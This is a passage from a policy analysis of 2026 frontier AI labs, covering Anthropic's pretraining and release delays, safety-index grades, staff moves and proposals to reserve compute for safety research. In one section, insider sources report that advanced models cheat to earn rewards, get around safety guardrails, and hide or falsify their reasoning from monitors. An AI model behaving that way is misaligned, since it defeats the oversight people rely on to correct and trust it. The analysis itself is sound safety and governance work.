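News reports often confused the first two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a release delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) used similar language. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly called it a training delay. Anthropic had not begun pretraining the model, so customers were months away from getting it even without the delay.

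Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. It paused the release because it had found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote in a passage Johnson quotes.

The release pause is the clearest case of any lab delaying a launch to wait for a particular safeguard. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had named the models and given their original launch dates. But a lab short of chips may not mind postponing a launch, so the question about motives applies here too.

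Anthropic has also reassigned staff indefinitely. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had moved in recent months to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of moving. Most of those who had already moved came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams.

### What the delays cost

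*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

The commercial damage could still be small. With the monthly factor of 1.08 from Gan's race model, a six-week delay would divide a lab's odds of winning the market by 1.11. A 33% chance of winning would fall to about 31%. A lab would consider the delay ruinous only if it believed the factor was much higher.

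A training run that starts six weeks late may also finish less than six weeks late. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If the cluster for a training run grew at the same rate, it would be about 1.17 times as large after six weeks (4^(6/52)). A run that would have taken twelve weeks in November would take a little over ten in January, and would finish about four weeks late.

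Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one does little to support the fear that markets punish a lab for slowing down.

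The staff moves may set Anthropic back more because they have no end date. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab that lost 10% of its capability researchers would progress about 6% more slowly with the same chips. Moving inference engineers has a further drawback during a shortage, because their work lets each chip serve more customers. Anthropic could recover some of that capacity if the engineers make classifiers and monitoring use less compute.

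### What the freed chips and staff did

Reports on the essay describe where the people went but not where the chips went. A training run that starts late leaves thousands of leased chips free for other work, and the effect on safety depends on who gets them. In the earlier example, a lab has 6 units of compute for safety research and 40 for a large training run. If all 40 units went to safety during the delay, the safety teams would have almost eight times their usual compute. If they all went to customers, the safety teams would have more time but still only 6 units.

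A more sceptical comment by Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one generation of models and wanted the chips for the later stages of their training. The "delay" would then be a normal gap between large runs.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would probably expose a trick like this after such a public statement. RogerDearnaley pointed to sacrifices beyond the delay, especially the researchers who had left capability work. That is the better reply, although pretraining staff are easiest to spare between runs. Archimedes's suspicion will look more reasonable if most of these researchers are back in their old jobs once the January run begins, and much less reasonable if the senior leaders are still working on safety in the summer.

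The moves also suggest that Anthropic thought it was at least as short of people for this work as of chips. But the new people will need compute for their experiments.

### Who can check

Almost everything known about these delays comes from Anthropic, though the embedded evaluators could change that. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. In the September essay, Amodei gave such evaluators the job of checking that a lab keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing both its training process and its finished models.

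Evaluators with that much access could settle most of the open questions. They could look for a schedule, written before the decision, that had pretraining starting in November, and check which jobs ran on the cluster instead. They could count how many transferred employees are still doing safety work after six months, and test whether the classifiers had improved before releases resumed.

Anthropic's own reports are not enough because, as Amodei concedes, the company publishes hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluators' reports could have the same problem, since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment and could do so again. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers, while these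 evaluators are at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related objection to the labs' earlier pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions that each company makes as it goes along. The same criticism could be made of Anthropic's autumn delays, because the company chose when to begin them and will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

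### Objections to the race to the top

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection is that copying Anthropic would not make the other labs safe enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. If Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz thinks, better safety practices at rival labs do not justify a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei's view depends on careful engineering and moderate caution being enough, and Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

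Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. After the White House accord on AI safety in September, however, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin included the comment in the October list of criticisms, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. If a lab can influence others from a close second place, it could accept delays much longer than six weeks.

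Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly accepted large commercial losses for safety, and he includes the Mythos delay among his examples. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Mowshowitz doesn't say that the Mythos delay was one of these, though a shortage of serving capacity would be such a consideration.

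RogerDearnaley uses a rough calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance of a good outcome is 67% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others more reckless. If the added competition lowered both chances by about 7 percentage points, the advantage would disappear. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that Anthropic speeds up the field when it leads, but disagree about whether its example does enough good to make up for that.

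Other critics worry less about launches than about AI that builds better AI. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's answer is the waiting period before a lab may use a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days for a future law, while Anthropic is trying 14 days.

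If labs produce a new generation about every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 12%, and the longer wait would lengthen it by 50% to 75%, assuming no other work could fill the gap. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

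## Safety work over time across the industry

Anthropic moved dozens of people into safety work in the autumn of 2026 and was moving more than 100 others, but outsiders don't know what share of its staff works on safety or what the share was in 2023. They know even less about most other labs. The measures repeated over several years mostly cover what companies publish and promise.

### Safety staff as a number and as a share

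In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked nine companies how many technical staff worked on safety, and published the results in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five companies answered the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who worked on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes. With a figure from only one company, the survey can't show a trend across the industry.

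Counts of the whole AI safety field don't fill the gap. A commenter objected that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A reply said that more labs would be added to the list of non-technical organisations, and that the count for these organisations relied on guesses about what fraction of their staff worked on AI safety.

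Even an exact headcount can be misleading without other figures to compare it with. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff while the whole company quadruples:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 |
| Capability researchers | 300 | 600 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 3,200 |
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety's share of all staff | 10% | 5% |
| Capability researchers per safety employee | 3 | 3 |

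In this example, safety work has grown, and its share of employees has halved only because the lab hired so many salespeople and support staff. Safety has kept pace with capability research. If 2,000 of the later 4,000 employees were capability researchers, safety's share would still be 5%, but there would be ten capability researchers for every safety employee, which would be a much better reason to worry than the halved share.

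Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with companies' deployment of AI. More organisations have responsible AI policies, and more countries have government institutes for AI safety or security. The report's category of responsible AI is very broad and includes privacy and legal questions, so the finding is weak evidence about alignment teams at frontier labs.

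Staff numbers could help show whether safety specialists are scarce, but only alongside the number of safety jobs a lab tried and failed to fill. Without that figure, a small team could mean either that the lab couldn't find people or that it didn't look very hard. Staff numbers don't measure a shortage of chips, and they will become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

### Closed teams and new ones

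OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and later its mission alignment team, among others. In the 2026 survey, it still listed eight subteams and projects in technical safety, covering subjects from interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to dangerous-capability tests. The closures alone therefore don't show that OpenAI has been steadily giving up safety research. One of the eight listed is called Automating Alignment. The Superalignment team's main plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, so at least part of its programme seems to have survived.

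Reorganisation can still weaken safety work. A team led by a senior executive has someone to argue for its budget, as the Superalignment team had until Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. To judge the effect of closing a team, outsiders would need to know how many of its members still do the same research a year later, and with how much compute.

Counting closed safety teams also makes companies that never did much safety work look better than they should, because they had little to close. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

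Closures are mainly evidence about priorities, though the Superalignment team was also short of compute.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, a rare attempt to rate the same companies repeatedly. For each edition, its staff collect public documents and survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades every company in six areas. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table combines the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), and the newest edition.

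| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

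The six companies in the index's first edition averaged 1.25 in December 2024, 1.74 a year later and 1.63 in July 2026. Most of the decline after December 2025 came from xAI and Z.ai.

The latest declines at the three leading labs are too small to mean much. OpenAI's score dropped by 0.03, which lowered its scorecard grade from a C+ to a C. If one of five reviewers lowered a company's grade in one area by a full letter, its score for that area would fall by 0.2 and its overall score by 0.03.

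The earlier rise is substantial, but it doesn't show that labs were doing much more safety work. In July 2026 Anthropic had the same letter grades as in December 2024 for risk assessment (C+), current harms (B−) and existential safety (D+), which covers plans and research for controlling far more capable AI. It improved in the other three areas (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing), where companies can raise their grades by writing better policies and publishing more.

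Part of the rise in grades may also have come from more labs answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with its specific questions, and the institute lowered the other labs' transparency grades by one step. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI had joined them by July 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed that December, and Meta in 2026. A lab that starts to describe its existing practices can get a better grade without changing them. In 2026, xAI did not respond, for the first time, and its information-sharing grade fell from a C to a D.

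The index itself has changed too, from 42 indicators in the first edition to 37 in the newest. Only four of the seven original reviewers were still on the panel in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns probably make the grades harsher, but they wouldn't produce a trend unless the panel also became stricter over time.

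The index shares material with two other ratings, so agreement among the three would be weaker evidence than if they were independent. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the same frameworks, and uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research.

The most worrying recent change among the leading companies is in risk assessment, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades both fell from a B to a C+ in half a year. Reviewers complained that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. They also noted that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after the company's staff had been using it widely.

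No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model assessed in the 2026 edition. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. In 2024, the reviewers had singled out OpenAI's uplift studies for praise. Companies have run trials on other models, so they haven't necessarily abandoned the method. The trials need volunteers and a lot of time, so a fast release schedule would explain their absence better than a lack of chips.

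The index doesn't measure how many chips safety teams have, so it can't directly show a shortage of compute. The institute also says it can't verify companies' claims or see how much they invest in protecting model weights.

### Promises kept and promises weakened

In 2024 all six companies in the first index signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from a summit in Seoul. Each promised to develop a safety framework that set thresholds for unacceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by December 2024. Meta and xAI had done so by July 2026, but Z.ai had not.

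According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges in their safety frameworks to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel raised the grade for Anthropic's framework from a C+ to a B− over the same half-year. Reviewers liked its detailed definitions and provisions for outside review, which evidently outweighed the lost pledge.

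An audit that measures only the share of promises kept can reward a lab for withdrawing the ones it is breaking. A lab that keeps six of its ten promises scores 60%. If it then withdraws the other four, its score rises to 100% without any additional safety work. An audit covering several years therefore has to compare labs with their original promises as well as their current ones.

Companies' reports on their own progress have a similar problem. In the survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. A demanding framework takes longer to implement than a modest one, so these answers don't show that OpenAI is behind the others.

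The weakened pledges are evidence of competition more than compute scarcity. Reviewers objected that developers no longer have to apply their rules strictly if their competitors don't apply similar ones.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, and reviewers praised its system for watermarking AI-generated content. The company's chief executive has said he would support a pause in frontier development, although the institute notes that all such offers depend on many other companies stopping too. The reviewers' main criticism was that outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

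In the survey, Google DeepMind acknowledged making "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. It had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. Critics complained about a similar gap with OpenAI's o1.

Meta was the only company whose score rose between the last two editions. It published a more detailed framework, ran more tests, and offered rewards to people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But its framework does not give the board power over releases, and reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

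Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on how well its models can do AI research. The company has published a framework with thresholds, but it has no procedure for how crossing a threshold should affect the decision to release a model.

A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for xAI's weak record. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rented chips to Anthropic in 2026, so it could presumably have spared some for a safety team. Anthropic had the highest score in the index even though it was renting those chips and rationing its customers' use. Five or six companies are too few for a statistical test, but the contrast suggests that the differences between labs depend more on priorities than on chips.

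### The leading Chinese developers

Z.ai's survey answers look better than its overall grade. It said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live emergency drill in the previous year. It also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. But Z.ai has not published a safety framework, and it is keeping its plan for controlling far more capable AI private, saying the field is changing too quickly.

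Alibaba Cloud has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for security across the company. Reviewers found it more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which an agent acted without permission. DeepSeek's score fell to 0.47, a drop of more than half between the last two editions. It has not published a framework and has never answered the survey, so the score may partly reflect how little outsiders know. In 2025 the institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking out more about the risks of frontier AI.

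The institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary documents common in the West. But the reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades owed more to Chinese rules than to the companies' own initiative. Mistral, the French developer at the bottom of the table, objected to the index, telling Axios that its customers can build their own safety controls because it publishes its models' weights.

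The index credits Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers with progress, but not with delaying any launch for safety. They may still have delayed some models. A company that hasn't announced a release date can postpone a launch for a month without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's delays are better known because the company chose to publicise them, so it is hard to compare labs by counting delays.

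### What employees have said since 2025

In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Resignations like these get far more attention than colleagues' decisions to stay.

Growth alone can also make protest resignations more frequent. If 2% of a lab's safety researchers quit in public protest every year, a team of 50 would produce one such resignation a year and a team of 400 would produce eight. Newspaper readers would see a worsening crisis, even though the rate had not changed. A better measure would compare the rate at which safety researchers leave with the rate for capability researchers at the same lab.

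People also have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI's former exit agreements showed. By mid-2026, only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. So a lack of complaints from xAI or DeepSeek is not good evidence that their employees are satisfied.

The broadest recent testimony comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the labs. They said many employees no longer believed that the labs' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

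The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at cheating to earn rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

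People have also debated keeping future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

It is hard to know how common these doubts are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The summer's open letter on pacing, signed by 1,224 employees, is useful supporting evidence, but someone could sign it without thinking any current model is too dangerous to release.

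The sources were also talking about unreleased models, so their account is evidence that safety research has fallen behind capabilities and that some employees fear a premature launch, but it doesn't show that one has happened. Safety research could fall behind even if its staff and budget were growing quickly, because the problem it has to solve is getting harder.

Several employees raised concerns about priorities with Mills, saying they feared that executives would choose profits over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The technical problems, however, come from a shortage of methods, and more compute would help with them only if researchers had promising ideas they didn't have the chips to test. Members of the Superalignment team said they were in that position in 2024. An annual anonymous survey of how many experiments safety researchers had dropped for lack of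 chips would show whether the team's successors are in the same position.

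## Proposals to reserve computing power for safety

Several proposals from 2026 would set a minimum share of compute for safety, forbid training and launches until safeguards are ready, or require labs to publish how much compute they give to safety. A minimum share and a ban protect different kinds of work, because a lab could give a quarter of its chips to safety research and still launch a model after two weeks of testing, or finish its safeguards before every launch and still give long-term alignment research too little compute.

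### Publishing the split

In the scheme that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026, a lab logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how many chip-hours the job used, who started it and what type of chip it ran on. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the data and links to any other jobs or agents the job started. The lab converts its chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute stood idle. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

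Their invented example of a lab that isn't slowing down looks like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% |
| Serving that also feeds training | 2% |

The last row covers answers to customers that the lab later uses to train its models. Adding that row to capability research gives 66%. In the example with pacing, capability work falls to 20% and serving rises to 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else instead of 15%.

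Reports every two weeks would show trends that Anthropic's figure for one week in July could not, including whether safety research loses chips in the weeks before a launch. Explaining why would require labs to also log the compute requests they refused.

Publishing how a lab splits its compute between safety and other work wouldn't give safety teams more chips, but it would use few chips itself. Most of the added work would be record-keeping. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not yet have the records an auditor would need.

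### Telling safety research from capability research

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that many cases are hard to classify. They care less about the exact definition than about preventing labs from hiding work that greatly improves their models by labeling it as something else.

To make it harder to hide capability research under other labels, each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects not labelled as capability research, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute used by such projects actually went to capability research, 30 independent draws would include some of it 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the sampled project as capability research.

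A lab could also run research on chips left out of the count, so Dean and Larsen want labs to state explicitly that they don't. They think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if labs were under strong pressure to cheat. An error of that size would hardly obscure a drop in capability work from 66% to 20%. But if it means six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that the example lab uses for research that doesn't advance capabilities. The scheme would be much better at checking that labs have slowed down than at measuring how much safety research they do.

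### Minimum shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring US labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% for safety research. Labs would have to publish the code and results of this research. This would avoid the problem of defining safety research, because a lab that used the 25% for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Labs could also meet the 25% requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

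| Use | Dean and Larsen's example without pacing | Their example with pacing | AI Futures Project's minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 66% | 20% | At most 5% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% | At least 25%, for published safety research |

A lab won't use its best code and algorithms in a safety experiment if it must then publish them, and experiments on outdated systems may teach researchers less about the models that matter. The group therefore exempts some material from publication, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and lets researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. It would start the safety minimum at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if labs wasted all of it on capability research. It would raise the minimum only once the rules worked.

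A 5% minimum would change little at Anthropic if safety's share of its total compute is near the 4.2% estimated under the earlier assumptions. It would matter more at a lab that does almost no safety research. It would also stop any lab from cutting safety compute to nothing during a shortage, and because the minimum is a percentage, safety teams would get more chips as the lab's total compute grew.

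Raising safety's share of compute from 4% to 25% would be a much bigger change, and labs might not have enough staff to use the extra compute well. In Greenblatt's formula, 6.25 times as much compute with the same staff makes progress only about 2.3 times as fast. This is another reason to raise the minimum gradually, although AI agents could do some of the extra work.

The minimum for customers would affect the shortage most. A lab like the one in Dean and Larsen's example would have more than three times as much compute for customers, so it could stop rationing their use and earn more. Only capability research would still be short of compute. Labs might try to get around this by paying an outside company to generate training data with their models, which would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers'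 conversations.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. A model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Unlike Gan's race model, this one has a single lab, and a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much customers lose.

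The lab starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At this split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Catastrophe here means losing control of AI during this transition.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes AI less dangerous from then on. If s is safety's share of compute, knowledge grows at a speed proportional to

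½ + ½ × √(s/5%)

As in Gan's race model, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. Dedicated compute speeds up only the other half, with diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

If a lab takes the extra chips from customers, its timetable for new capabilities does not change, but customers get less service until the 18 months are over. If it takes them from capability research, its progress slows, and more safety knowledge can build up before each new level of capability. However, the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

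Once the lab finishes the 18 months of development, it no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers. Slower research delays this, and the more of these chips customers can use, the more they lose from the delay. This further loss determines which source of compute involves the smaller total loss. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. If customers have 35.2% of compute before development ends and c afterwards, finishing raises the value of their service by a fraction of √(c/35.2%) − 1.

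| Customers' share after the end (c) | Rise in the value of service | Cheaper source of extra safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | Capability research |
| 63.5% | 34% | Equal |
| 95% | 64% | Customers |

The threshold is 63.5%. If customers can use more than that share after the end, the lab should take the chips from them; otherwise, it should also slow capability research.

In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise have had over the 18 months. If the lab raises safety research's share of compute to 14.8% and holds it there, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and then cuts the share to 5%. Starting high works better because customers lose less from service cuts made early, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker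 models, and because early safety knowledge makes the whole remaining period safer. Also slowing capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan writes the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the 18 months. The best schedule reduces H by about 49% whether the chance starts at 75% (from 1.39 to 0.71) or 25% (from 0.29 to 0.15).

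### What drives Gan's numbers

Gan assumes that safety research works, and set its effectiveness in the model so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In a version of the model where the danger continues, reserving a constant share for safety, taken from the computing power that serves customers, leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

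The answer to who should give up the chips depends on other assumptions. With any one of these changes, capability research becomes the cheaper source no matter how many chips customers can use afterwards:

- capability research starts with more than 64% of compute instead of 50%
- progress in capabilities depends only weakly on compute, so slowing research causes little delay
- customers get little value from each additional chip
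- nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half

The length of the period hardly matters.

The first of these changes may describe Anthropic. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research, not from customers whose use it already rations. That is probably right during a shortage, although free users and internal use could account for enough of the 73% to put research below the 64% line.

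Gan also tested the effect of a regulator choosing a fixed split before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about how productive the research is made little difference. Not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capabilities could raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points in the main case, compared with a fully informed choice. That is a good reason to work on the classification problem that Dean and Larsen describe, even if it delays a minimum share.

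The model leaves out rivals' reactions and the possibility that a regulated lab would buy fewer chips, so it can't predict the effect of a law, though it can help compare ways of paying for safety research.

### Limits on capability research

A cap on capability research slows a lab less than its size suggests. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of research compute, and the lab keeps adding chips. If capability research gets a share x instead of 50%, the lab needs

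12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(x/50%)) months

Halving the share to 25% extends the 18 months to about 22, and cutting it to 10% extends them to about 28. The AI Futures Project's minimums would have roughly the same effect as a 10% share, because the group expects published safety research to help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would.

A constant cap also gives a lab most of the extra time early, when its models are less capable. The AI Futures Project thinks time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger models can help with alignment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. Only once a set threshold is passed would it encourage labs to move compute from that research to other uses, such as serving customers and building applications.

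Dario Amodei recommends a waiting period that limits the use of AI labour rather than chips. Under Anthropic's 14-day trial, staff may not use a new frontier model for capability research at first, but Parekh notes that they may use it for safety and security. Safety teams therefore have Anthropic's best model for research to themselves for two weeks, if they have the chips to run it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delays, which have wide uncertainty. The estimates for waiting periods assume that labs apply the rule to every improved model.

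| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks that figure slightly understates the effect. Even so, outsiders who judge a lab's restraint by the length of its announced delays could be badly misled.

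The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. A law that made every American lab wait would remove much of that pressure.

### Bans on training without matching safeguards

Amodei would rather regulate what a model can do than how a lab divides its chips. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes his proposal to block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security." His November essay also proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model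 or using it internally, long before a public launch.

His position has become stricter since June, when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to block or deter dangerous deployments. The November essay would extend that power to training and internal use.

Such a ban would directly change the order of work. If a chip shortage held up the safeguards, the lab would have to delay the model. It would then have a strong reason to give the safeguards whatever chips and staff they needed, without having to meet a quota of compute that some safety work doesn't need.

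The rule would help long-term alignment research less, because the regulator would check only the safety work for the next model. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its own proposal for a legal limit on the risk each company may create.

A requirement for "corresponding improvements" in safety also means someone has to decide whether safety has improved enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers limits on research compute, which auditors can count. The count is less objective if auditors can't tell safety research from capability research, but a 20% cap on everything that might improve capabilities would still be easier to enforce than the "corresponding improvements" requirement.

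OpenAI's leaders also want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive limits. Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, according to Kaplan. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit while later training made the model much more dangerous. Any limit based on loss would therefore also require tests of the finished model.

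### What existing rules require before release

Governments already require some safety work, but none of the main rules says how a lab must divide its compute.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release |
| EU AI Act | Law | Testing of the most capable general-purpose models, reduction of serious risks, and security |
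| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access to leading models up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, internal controls, and independent audits |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide what to include. A lab that commits to little in its framework can launch as soon as its paperwork is ready. Anthropic says New York law also requires a framework and system cards.

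The EU AI Act goes further because it requires companies to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. More detailed expectations, including 20 business days for outside testing, are in the voluntary code of practice. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

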